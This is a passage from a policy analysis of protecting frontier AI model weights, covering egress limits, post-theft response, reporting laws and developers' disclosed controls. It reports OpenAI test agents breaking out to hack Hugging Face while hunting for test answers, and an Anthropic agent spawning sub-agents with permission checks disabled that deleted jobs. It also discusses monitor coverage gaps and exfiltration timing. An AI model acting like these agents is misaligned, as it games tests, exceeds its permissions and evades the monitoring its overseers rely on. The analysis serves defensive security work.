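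The Hugging Face intrusion is a better test of detection against an outsider, though whether detection comes in time depends on how fast the intruder can copy data out. Suppose the agents had wanted a 1-terabyte model, compressed it 16-fold and started copying as soon as they got in. At 100 megabits per second, they would have finished in 83 minutes, long before Hugging Face noticed anything. Copying would have taken almost six days at 1 megabit per second, so discovery after two and a half days would have been soon enough.

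OpenAI's agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert on 19 July. That is long enough to send out the entire compressed model, about 62,500 megabytes, at 1 megabit per second, but only about 3% of it at 16 kilobits per second. A strict limit would also have greatly reduced the risk from the slow reaction that Sunday. In five and a half hours, an intruder can send out the compressed model four times at 100 megabits per second, but only about 40 megabytes of it at 16 kilobits per second. A tight egress limit can therefore make mediocre detection good enough, and even very good detection may be too slow without one.

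### How far the incident carries over to a theft of weights

The agents were looking for test answers, and neither company has reported a theft of model weights. They also started inside OpenAI's network, so their success doesn't show how hard it is for an outsider to get in.

They were also unusually noisy. They scanned the network and overloaded a server until it failed, and both actions set off alerts. The Next Web quotes Nico Waisman of the security company XBOW as saying that the agent had no reason to be quiet because nobody had asked it to be. A spy would try much harder to look normal, so OpenAI would probably take longer to notice one than these alerts suggest.

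The agents moved through Hugging Face faster than many human teams would, because hundreds of them could try different routes at once and share what they learned. Their speed made them harder to defend against than most attackers by leaving the defenders less time. Any group with similar models can now attack in the same way, and it could also instruct the models to be discreet.

OpenAI could read the intruders' reasoning, switch them off and change how they behaved, options it would lack against a foreign intelligence service. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT. The incident is therefore more informative about controlling one's own models than about catching thieves. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models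 hacked real systems during testing (Sabin 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the Hugging Face case as the most severe of its kind that the company had found among its own models.

The evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues worked independently and without pay, but they studied the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. Outsiders have therefore not been able to check what the staff knew on 27 June or why they let the run continue.

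## What can be done once weights have been stolen

If a developer learns of a theft after the thief has a complete copy of the weights, it cannot get the copy back. Security specialists disagree about how much a developer can still plan for in that case.

Developers have reason to plan for a theft because, until they reach SL5, a capable state that makes a serious attempt has a fair chance of succeeding. Some decisions after a theft, such as whether to warn a foreign government before the facts are clear, are also hard to make well in a hurry.

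A developer has few tools left once its weights have been stolen. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the usual responses to a dangerous incident: blocking the users responsible, limiting how often people can query the model, disabling some of its features, restricting what customers may use it for, and shutting it down. These all depend on the developer running the model, and Tech Policy Press notes that they do little or nothing once weights are public. The developer has no control over a private stolen copy either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves also lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution that developers have.

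A response plan can reduce the harm a stolen copy does, even if the developer cannot recover the copy, for example by giving likely targets time to prepare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of theft is 20% and a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $200 million. A plan that reduces the harm by 5% saves $10 million on average, the same as hardening that reduces the chance of theft by 5%, from 20% to 19%. If the developer discovers only half of all thefts in time to use the plan, the saving falls to $5 million, which is probably still more than the plan and a few exercises would cost. The argument depends on whether a plan can reduce the harm by even 5%.

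### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass it on to others, so there was no central server that Meta could ask to have shut down.

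Meta said it would keep sharing its models with researchers. It also sent copyright takedown requests, and the code-hosting site GitHub removed a program that downloaded the weights, but copies remained easy to find. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

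In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only through its own service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older model. He did not demand the upload's removal, and suggested on its page that the user might credit Mistral. The files stayed up, and other people published modified versions. Mistral released a stronger model the following month.

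Neither company regained control of its weights, and both responded by releasing better models. A newer model can protect a company's sales, but it does not make the old one less useful for an attack. The leaks are also an imperfect guide to theft by a state. In both cases the weights came from people with authorised access and appeared in public at once, so the owners soon found out. A spy agency would keep its copy secret, so far fewer people would have the model, but the developer might never learn of the theft and so would not know to warn anyone.

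### The first hours

Staff first have to find out which version of the model the thief took and whether the thief also has the code for running it. The version matters because one without safety restrictions is dangerous immediately. Staff may be able to establish both facts from logs of file access and network traffic, but an intruder with enough control can alter the logs, and the company may already have deleted the oldest ones.

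A hardware egress cap gives firmer evidence of how much could have been stolen. At 16 kilobits per second, at most 5.2 gigabytes can leave an enclave in 30 days, which is about 8% of a 1-terabyte model after 16-fold compression. The developer could then rule out a complete theft over that connection in that time, even if it trusted none of its logs.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks developers to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies of the affected systems before containing the attack. That is good advice once the theft is over, but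 if data may still be leaving, it makes more sense to cut the connection first and accept the loss of some evidence.

If the copy is incomplete, closing the route the intruder is using can still save the weights. For a suspected leak through a model's answers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests temporarily reducing how much output the users involved can receive. If related alerts appear on separate systems, the developer should bring in its incident response team and try to work out who is behind them. Watching an intruder to learn all of their routes, as investigators sometimes prefer to do, risks giving them time to finish copying the weights.

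Even if the thief has already copied all the weights, closing the route they used protects the developer's next model and its other secrets. This matters a lot to a company that trains new models every few months, because the same intruder could steal those too.

Changing passwords and encryption keys protects only what the developer still holds. New passwords stop the thief from returning with the old ones. New encryption keys protect the remaining files, as when OpenAI locked and rekeyed models in July 2026, but they don't stop the thief from using a copy that is already decrypted.

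If the thief took only encrypted files, the old key will still decrypt his copy even after the developer adopts a new one. The developer therefore has to re-encrypt its own files with the new key and destroy every copy of the old key. Otherwise the thief could return and steal the old key, which is only 32 bytes, so no practical egress limit would delay him.

### Whether the thief can use the model

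The next task is to estimate what the thief can do with the weights. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could hold it. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens. Any state with an intelligence service could afford that. Some criminal groups could too, but they would need to find someone willing to rent them the chips.

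Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief such as Russia would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. An exception might be a model that nobody else offers and that performs unusually well for its price.

The thief's hardware therefore affects the scale of the danger more than whether there is any. A few servers can support a small team of hackers, but automating AI research or running thousands of agents at once takes far more. A developer that suspects a state with large data centres of the theft should expect both.

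A thief needs code that matches the model's architecture, but this causes only a short delay. An intruder who stole the code along with the weights can run the model almost immediately, and one who didn't may be able to reconstruct the code from the weights. The LLaMA leak shows how quickly estimates of the hardware needed can go out of date once weights are public. In early March 2023, running the model comfortably required specialised hardware, but by the middle of the month a laptop was enough for the smallest version.

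### Warning others and strengthening defences

Fast detection matters even when it comes too late to save the weights, because the developer can still warn likely targets. Suppose the thief needs 30 days after the theft to set up the model and prepare an attack. If the developer warns the likely targets on the fifth day, they have 25 days to get ready. If it takes 122 days to discover the theft, the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, the thief has already been using the model for about three months.

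A developer whose weights have been stolen should usually tell governments first, because their intelligence agencies may know who stole the weights and why. Other AI developers need to know how the thief got in, since they may use the same supplier or the same flawed software. Likely targets of attacks using the model, such as banks and hospitals, need to know what it can do. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked improved sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among their priorities for AI security.

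A public warning gives the thief a reason to hide better, reveals to other criminals that a copy exists, and may turn out to be wrong. A developer can limit these risks by informing governments and other developers privately first. But targets take no precautions while the theft is secret, so the plan should set in advance how much evidence is enough to go public.

Warnings help more if the recipients can act on them. The developer has an advantage in defending against cyberattacks because it still has the model and often has more computing power than the thief. It can search widely used software for flaws that the stolen copy is likely to find and give the software's makers time to fix them, although patches protect only the organisations that install them. A theft would make automated defence and information sharing between government and industry more urgent. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set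 of policy proposals for the US government, already calls for more of both as models become better at hacking.

Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccine stocks and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, are much slower to build. They take months or years, so a warning after the theft would come too late to change much. If a model could give serious help with such weapons, governments need to start on these defences before anyone steals it.

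### Tracing copies and pursuing the thief

A fingerprint is a hidden feature that identifies a copy of a model. A developer can make tiny changes to the weights of each copy it hands out, so that it can trace a leaked file to the person who received it. It can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, which lets it test a suspicious online service without seeing the service's weights.

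Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, but the company did not say whether it used the watermark to identify the customer. Compression and further training can weaken a fingerprint. The developer also cannot test for one if the thief never lets outsiders use the model.

Takedown requests can get copies removed from large websites, which makes the weights harder for casual users to find, but they did not remove LLaMA from circulation. Their legal basis is also uncertain, because an automated process produces the weights and courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects them. Requests may be more useful when sent to cloud companies, which can refuse to run a model they know is stolen. That would hinder a criminal group that rents its chips, but not a state that owns them.

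Prosecution works best against employees and contractors who live within the courts' jurisdiction, and it may discourage others from taking bribes. Foreign intelligence officers who work from their own country have little reason to fear it.

Sanctions can cut off companies that profit from stolen weights. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill in April 2026 that would require the government to assess "model extraction" attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The bill responds to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Distillation does not give the company the original weights, but similar sanctions could apply to a company that sold access to a stolen model.

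All these penalties are more useful for deterring theft than for responding to it. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. Deterrence requires the government to identify the thief with some confidence, so logs and fingerprints may help protect future models even though they cannot retrieve a stolen one.

### Who must be told, and how fast

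The AI incident reporting rules in California, New York and the EU all cover the theft of weights, but the two US laws generally do not require a report until somebody is hurt.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This limit was deliberate, as an analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

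Other parts of the definition could cover some thefts in which nobody is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, and this can be more than $1 billion in property damage, for example from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model's deception of its developer to smuggle out its own weights could also count, if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

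SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and an ordinary theft of weights becomes one only after someone has died or been injured. A developer that expects its stolen model to cause deaths next week would have strong reasons to call the police, but this provision does not clearly require it to.

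The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 covered any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amending bill introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced that definition with California's narrower one, including the condition about death or injury. The amended act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe so. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

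The EU's rules on theft are stricter. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. Reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Under the code, exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights, the transfer of weights, and a model copying itself out.

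The first report covers when and how the incident happened, what harm followed and what the company is doing in response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to reduce the wider risks, so it can count as resolved while the thief still has the weights.

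The EU rules less clearly cover a theft that has not harmed anyone. The code gives priority to the definitions in the EU's AI Act, and the act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, requires a result such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that the theft has not yet led to any of these. However, the code explicitly mentions weight exfiltration, and where its meaning is in doubt, it should be read in favour of its purpose of reducing systemic risks. Losing exclusive control of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might also count as serious harm to property. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists the five-day deadline for weight exfiltration without conditions, and a careful developer would report the theft.

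| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force for companies that signed it |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline for a reportable theft | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
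| Theft that injures nobody | Usually no report | Usually no report | Report expected, with some legal doubt |

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 February 2027 that a foreign government has copied its newest model, and nobody has been harmed. The developer would have to report the theft to the AI Office by 6 February, but usually would not have to report it to California or New York. If the stolen model were used in March to help shut down a hospital and patients were harmed, both states' reporting deadlines would start once the developer learned that its model was involved. It might never learn this, because an attacker has no reason to reveal which model he used.

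The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents also binds developers that have not signed it. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report early. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws for a similar reason. None of these rules requires a developer to warn its competitors or the thief's likely targets, so the plan has to cover that separately.

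### Published plans and rehearsals

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is among the most detailed published guides to AI incidents, and it lists the theft of weights as an incident type. However, its example is a rival who reverse-engineers a chatbot to copy its behaviour, which is closer to distillation than to stealing weights. The framework recommends that organisations write a playbook for the exfiltration of models or data, but none of its six sample playbooks is about stolen weights. Five cover poisoned data or malicious instructions. The sixth covers stolen cloud credentials and could help stop an intruder before they reach the weights.

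Its recovery measures are to return to an earlier version of the model, retrain it from trusted data and change the keys. These make sense if someone has tampered with the model, but restoring it after a theft achieves nothing, because the developer's own copy still works.

The coalition's advice on preparation is more useful. The coalition recommends discussing an imagined incident every quarter with lawyers and communications staff, and practising how to respond to model extraction and notify regulators. It also wants each organisation to decide beforehand who may declare an incident and who may take a model offline. A frontier developer could adapt this to weight theft by naming someone who can cut outgoing traffic at any hour without asking permission. It could also prepare a short summary of each model's most dangerous abilities, ready to send to governments.

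Tech Policy Press examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in December 2024 and found no detailed, actionable plan in any of them for incidents after a model's release. Anthropic had promised to develop internal procedures for such incidents but gave few details. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A theft of weights that injures no one usually does not count as such an incident, so a company can comply without mentioning theft.

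No frontier developer appears to have published a specific plan for responding to stolen weights or announced that it has rehearsed one. Some may have planned or rehearsed privately, and they have good reasons not to reveal parts of a plan, such as the evidence that would trigger a public warning. But a developer would not help a thief by disclosing that it holds exercises, how often it holds them and whether governments take part.

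## What frontier developers have built and disclosed

Frontier developers have published more about protecting weights than about responding to a theft, and they withhold many details of both. Anthropic has given the fullest account. OpenAI has mostly published rules for containing and stopping its own models, many written since July 2026. Google DeepMind has published the levels of security it aims for, but few of the measures for reaching them.

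### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's current protections date from May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard of its own, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which differs from RAND's SL3. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) names four main security improvements: limits on outgoing bandwidth, formal procedures for changing systems, control over which software runs on staff devices, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive access.

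In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expanded this to ten controls. In plain words:

1. Network limits slow the transfer of data out of sensitive environments.
2. A second employee must approve access to weights.
3. Only pre-approved software can run on employees' devices.
4. Staff log in with hardware keys, which do not work on fake login pages.
5. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
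6. Cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.
7. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
8. Barriers separate networks of different sensitivity.
9. A central system collects logs and automatically looks for unusual activity.
10. Sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

Eight of the ten measures are hardening, one is an egress limit and one is detection. Several of the eight are useful mainly after a compromise, so the programme is less prevention-first than it looks. Internal barriers matter once an attacker has taken over a machine. Hourly logins and the rule about network locations limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials.

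Anthropic says that the egress limit makes large thefts slower and easier to detect, but it has not published the rate. Depending on the rate, an intruder may need minutes or months to copy the weights. When it announced ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic said it expected to reach limits low enough to make it very difficult to finish a theft before detection, which implies that it had not yet reached them.

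The restriction on software follows the first of the Australian Signals Directorate's original top four measures. In its public description, Anthropic says the restriction covers employees' devices, where many intrusions start, but does not mention the servers that run the models.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the egress limit applies everywhere Anthropic keeps weights. Anthropic keeps them in many places because customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service.

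### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It puts three groups out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an employee or inventing a new chain of attacks; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to use zero-days in such chains; and "sophisticated insiders".

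Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer on a team with such access would qualify.

This exclusion makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 in one respect. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop an employee with significant access, and Anthropic does not claim that its protections would. Its actual defences may be stronger than it claims, since the rule requiring a second person's approval also hinders a dishonest engineer. Calling these groups "out of scope" does not mean that Anthropic would ignore an attack by one of them.

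According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer can currently stop the excluded attackers. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing sites come from providers whose security varies, and because models are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of using its models without safeguards, for instance by checking customers more strictly.

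A company that says publicly that it expects state attackers to get past its defences has accepted much of the case for assume-breach security. Its ability to detect intruders therefore matters at least as much as its barriers.

### What Anthropic's monitoring can see

Most of Anthropic's published detection figures concern its own AI agents, not human intruders. The two problems overlap because an agent could steal weights, and an intruder could use an agent to do it.

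In February, one Claude model was reviewing at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, produced for over 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Anthropic tested the first model on three sets of attacks. It caught 91% of the 187 invented attacks in one set, all 37 attacks in another, and 98% of the 46 in the third. But Anthropic did not include the second model in these tests. An attack that the first model caught could still have gone unnoticed among the false alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how often a person would have seen the attacks.

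According to the August report, Anthropic checks all the long-form reasoning from its common agent tools with a monitor that reads only the model's output. A newer monitor, which also reads the instructions, checks 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. ai.rud.is notes that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

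If the monitor picks actions at random, there is only an 18% chance that it checks at least one of 100 actions an agent takes in that part. With 25% coverage, the chance reaches 94% after ten actions. These monitors also review actions after the fact, so they can trigger an investigation but cannot interrupt a copy in progress.

They also don't cover every agent. Anthropic acknowledges that they can be disabled in simple ways, which it describes only in the private version of its report. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

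An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, and someone quietly copying weights would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

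Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. These are a sensible preventive response to a failure of detection, but the company still does not monitor all use of its sensitive machines.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label data for it had used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. The route and date resemble those of the Discord group's access to the same model, so this may be the same incident. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route that day, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not get any weights. A thief with access to the weights could have sent out two complete copies of a 1-terabyte model, compressed 16-fold, in that time at 1 megabit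 per second.

A listed control can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contract workers used Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the saved conversations found no worrying misuse. The filters do not protect weights, but an egress limit or an alarm could fail unnoticed in the same way.

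Anthropic may look worse than its competitors partly because it publishes more about its failures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) calls some of the August disclosures alarming but praises the company for revealing much that it did not have to.

### What Anthropic plans to add

Anthropic's public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists its main safety goals, with dates. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

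Anthropic's main hardening goal, due six months later, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version does not include the full list, but in October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and for the systems running directly on its own machines.

Anthropic has also changed its view of isolated networks. In May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main working environments under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell. It had put much less effort into physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is a smaller step than moving its research there.

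Another Anthropic project checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. The prototype works on Anthropic's live service and resembles academic proposals for re-running a model to catch hidden data. Anthropic presents it mainly as a way to protect the integrity of its models' output. The company has also begun cryptographically signing all the text its models exchange internally, which has so far revealed one rare, harmless fault.

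Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. That would make its weights far more valuable several months before the hardening deadline and at least a year before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

### OpenAI's rules for stopping its own models

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs strong security controls. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says the two together describe its practices.

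In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This evidence and the break-in at Hugging Face led the company to tighten its controls throughout training. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

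OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new system examines models' internal activity as well as what they write for signs of trouble, and uses automated investigators to look into suspicious cases.

Despite the stricter isolation, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for gaps. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires safety cases (written safety arguments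 with supporting evidence) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

In 35 seconds, a thief could send out about 0.7% of the compressed 1-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second, or 70% at 10 gigabits per second. However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI's deadlines for handling an alert allow up to an hour before that, which is long enough to send out 72% of the compressed model at 100 megabits per second. This response would still be much faster than the company's reaction on 19 July.

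These rules protect best against a model that misbehaves. Halting a model's output stops a thief who is hiding data in its answers, but not one who is copying the weight files from storage. Removing internet access from training systems helps in both cases because it leaves fewer ways to send data out.

OpenAI's most specific public description of weight protection is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). In it, OpenAI wrote that several people had to approve access to the storage for research weights, and that its research systems could send traffic only to listed internet destinations. It withheld the details of its detection systems. A list of destinations controls where data can go but not how much. The list also offers little protection if an intruder takes over a machine with wider access, as the agents did with the package server in July 2026.

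### Google DeepMind's target levels

Google DeepMind takes its security targets from RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends protection at roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.

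Such targets are easier to compare with an outside standard than Anthropic's own levels are. But the framework does not list the controls that would meet them, and setting them does not imply that Google DeepMind has met them. Google DeepMind also recommends the levels to the whole industry and warns that they do much less good if other developers do not adopt them.

If Anthropic's forecast about automated research is right, some developers could need SL4 on this scale in early 2027. Google's best-known defences, such as the BeyondCorp system for checking staff access, cover the whole company. Google has said much less about how it protects Gemini's weights.

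### The measures side by side

The table lists each measure once, under the first thing it does to protect weights. A ban on internet access counts as an egress limit of zero. Rules that restrict where data may go, but not how much, count as hardening. The table omits plans that a company has not yet carried out, which the text above covers. The last column sorts the benchmarks that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues drew up for RAND in the same way. Each level of those benchmarks builds on the one below.

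| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | RAND's SL3 and SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Eight of its ten controls, such as second-person approval, approved software and network barriers | Stricter isolation; several approvals for weight access; constant testing of containment | Targets from SL2 to SL4, depending on the model; company-wide access checks | Few copies and few authorised people; narrow interfaces; two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 |
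| Egress limits | Network cap at an undisclosed rate | No live internet access in frontier training | No specific measure published | Physical bandwidth limits among the steps towards SL5 |
| Detection | Central logs with automated alerts; partial monitoring of AI agents | Monitoring of models' reasoning, internal activity and tool use | Part of the target levels, without details | Monitoring of the systems that hold weights |
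| Incident response | General mention of "responsive controls" | 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm; halt within 35 seconds of an order | No specific measure published | Basic capability from SL1 upwards |
| Recovery planning | No specific plan published | No specific plan published | No specific plan published | Outside RAND's scope |

A company may have a measure even if its entry in the table is empty or vague. Anthropic redacts its reports to avoid helping attackers, and OpenAI has withheld details about detection for the same reason. Companies have more reason to hide detection than hardening, because learning which actions set off an alarm helps an attacker far more than learning that staff use hardware keys. The table therefore probably makes the companies look more focused on hardening than they are.

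Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the last row, because a company could confirm that it has a recovery plan without revealing anything useful to a thief. The companies may think of weight security only as keeping weights from getting out. In another 2026 risk document, Anthropic lists weight security under "blocking interventions", separately from its sections on monitoring and incident response.

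OpenAI's disclosed measures are the closest to assume breach, because its newest rules govern what happens after an alarm. But OpenAI wrote those rules in response to its own models, and they only partly cover human intruders. Anthropic's measures deal more with outside attackers and stolen credentials. Its weakest point, on the published evidence, is that it monitors little of its internal activity.

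### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli summary of the report, gives the same rating. Reuters could not independently verify the account.

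Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too harsh. An outsider may rate a company too low by missing controls it keeps secret, but may also miss hidden failures. Before July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its test agents shared a login to a server with internet access, so a review based on public documents would have missed it.

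The objection also does not change the main finding. SL3 is not meant for attacks by states, and Anthropic had already written in August that it could not stop the most capable states. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders is another reason to think "just below SL3" is about right. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier put frontier developers at roughly the same level, although its estimate and RAND's may rest on some of the same information.

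Rosen's proposed remedies are mostly preventive. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, lists isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, and notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies. That would help with detection too, because a security team that knows how a particular intelligence service works knows better what to look for.

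An assessor with internal access could test much of this directly. They could try to send a harmless file the size of a model's weights out of a protected environment, and record how far the transfer got before somebody stopped it. Neither company appears to have published the result of such a test.

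## Whether spending on hardening crowds out detection and recovery

The remedies that Rosen proposed for OpenAI and Anthropic, such as isolated networks and tighter limits on staff access, would take money, engineers and researchers' time. If these came from the teams that watch for intruders, hardening would crowd out detection, and the companies could have stronger barriers but fewer people to notice when one failed.

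Spending on hardening is most likely to crowd out detection and recovery when both need something in fixed supply, such as money, skilled staff or researchers' patience with security rules, and when they are substitutes, meaning that having more of one makes the other less useful. If they are complements, each makes the other more useful, so a sensible manager with a small budget will still buy some of both.

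A developer whose hardening stops most crude intrusions may need fewer analysts to investigate them, so spending less on detection is not always a mistake. Crowding out does harm when the same money would have reduced expected loss more if spent on detection or recovery planning instead of hardening.

### Reducing the chance of a loss or its size

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, give the example of an island that sometimes floods, where dikes make floods rarer and a store of food makes each flood less harmful.

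For a developer that cares only about the average outcome, the two combine by multiplication:

expected loss = chance of theft × size of the loss

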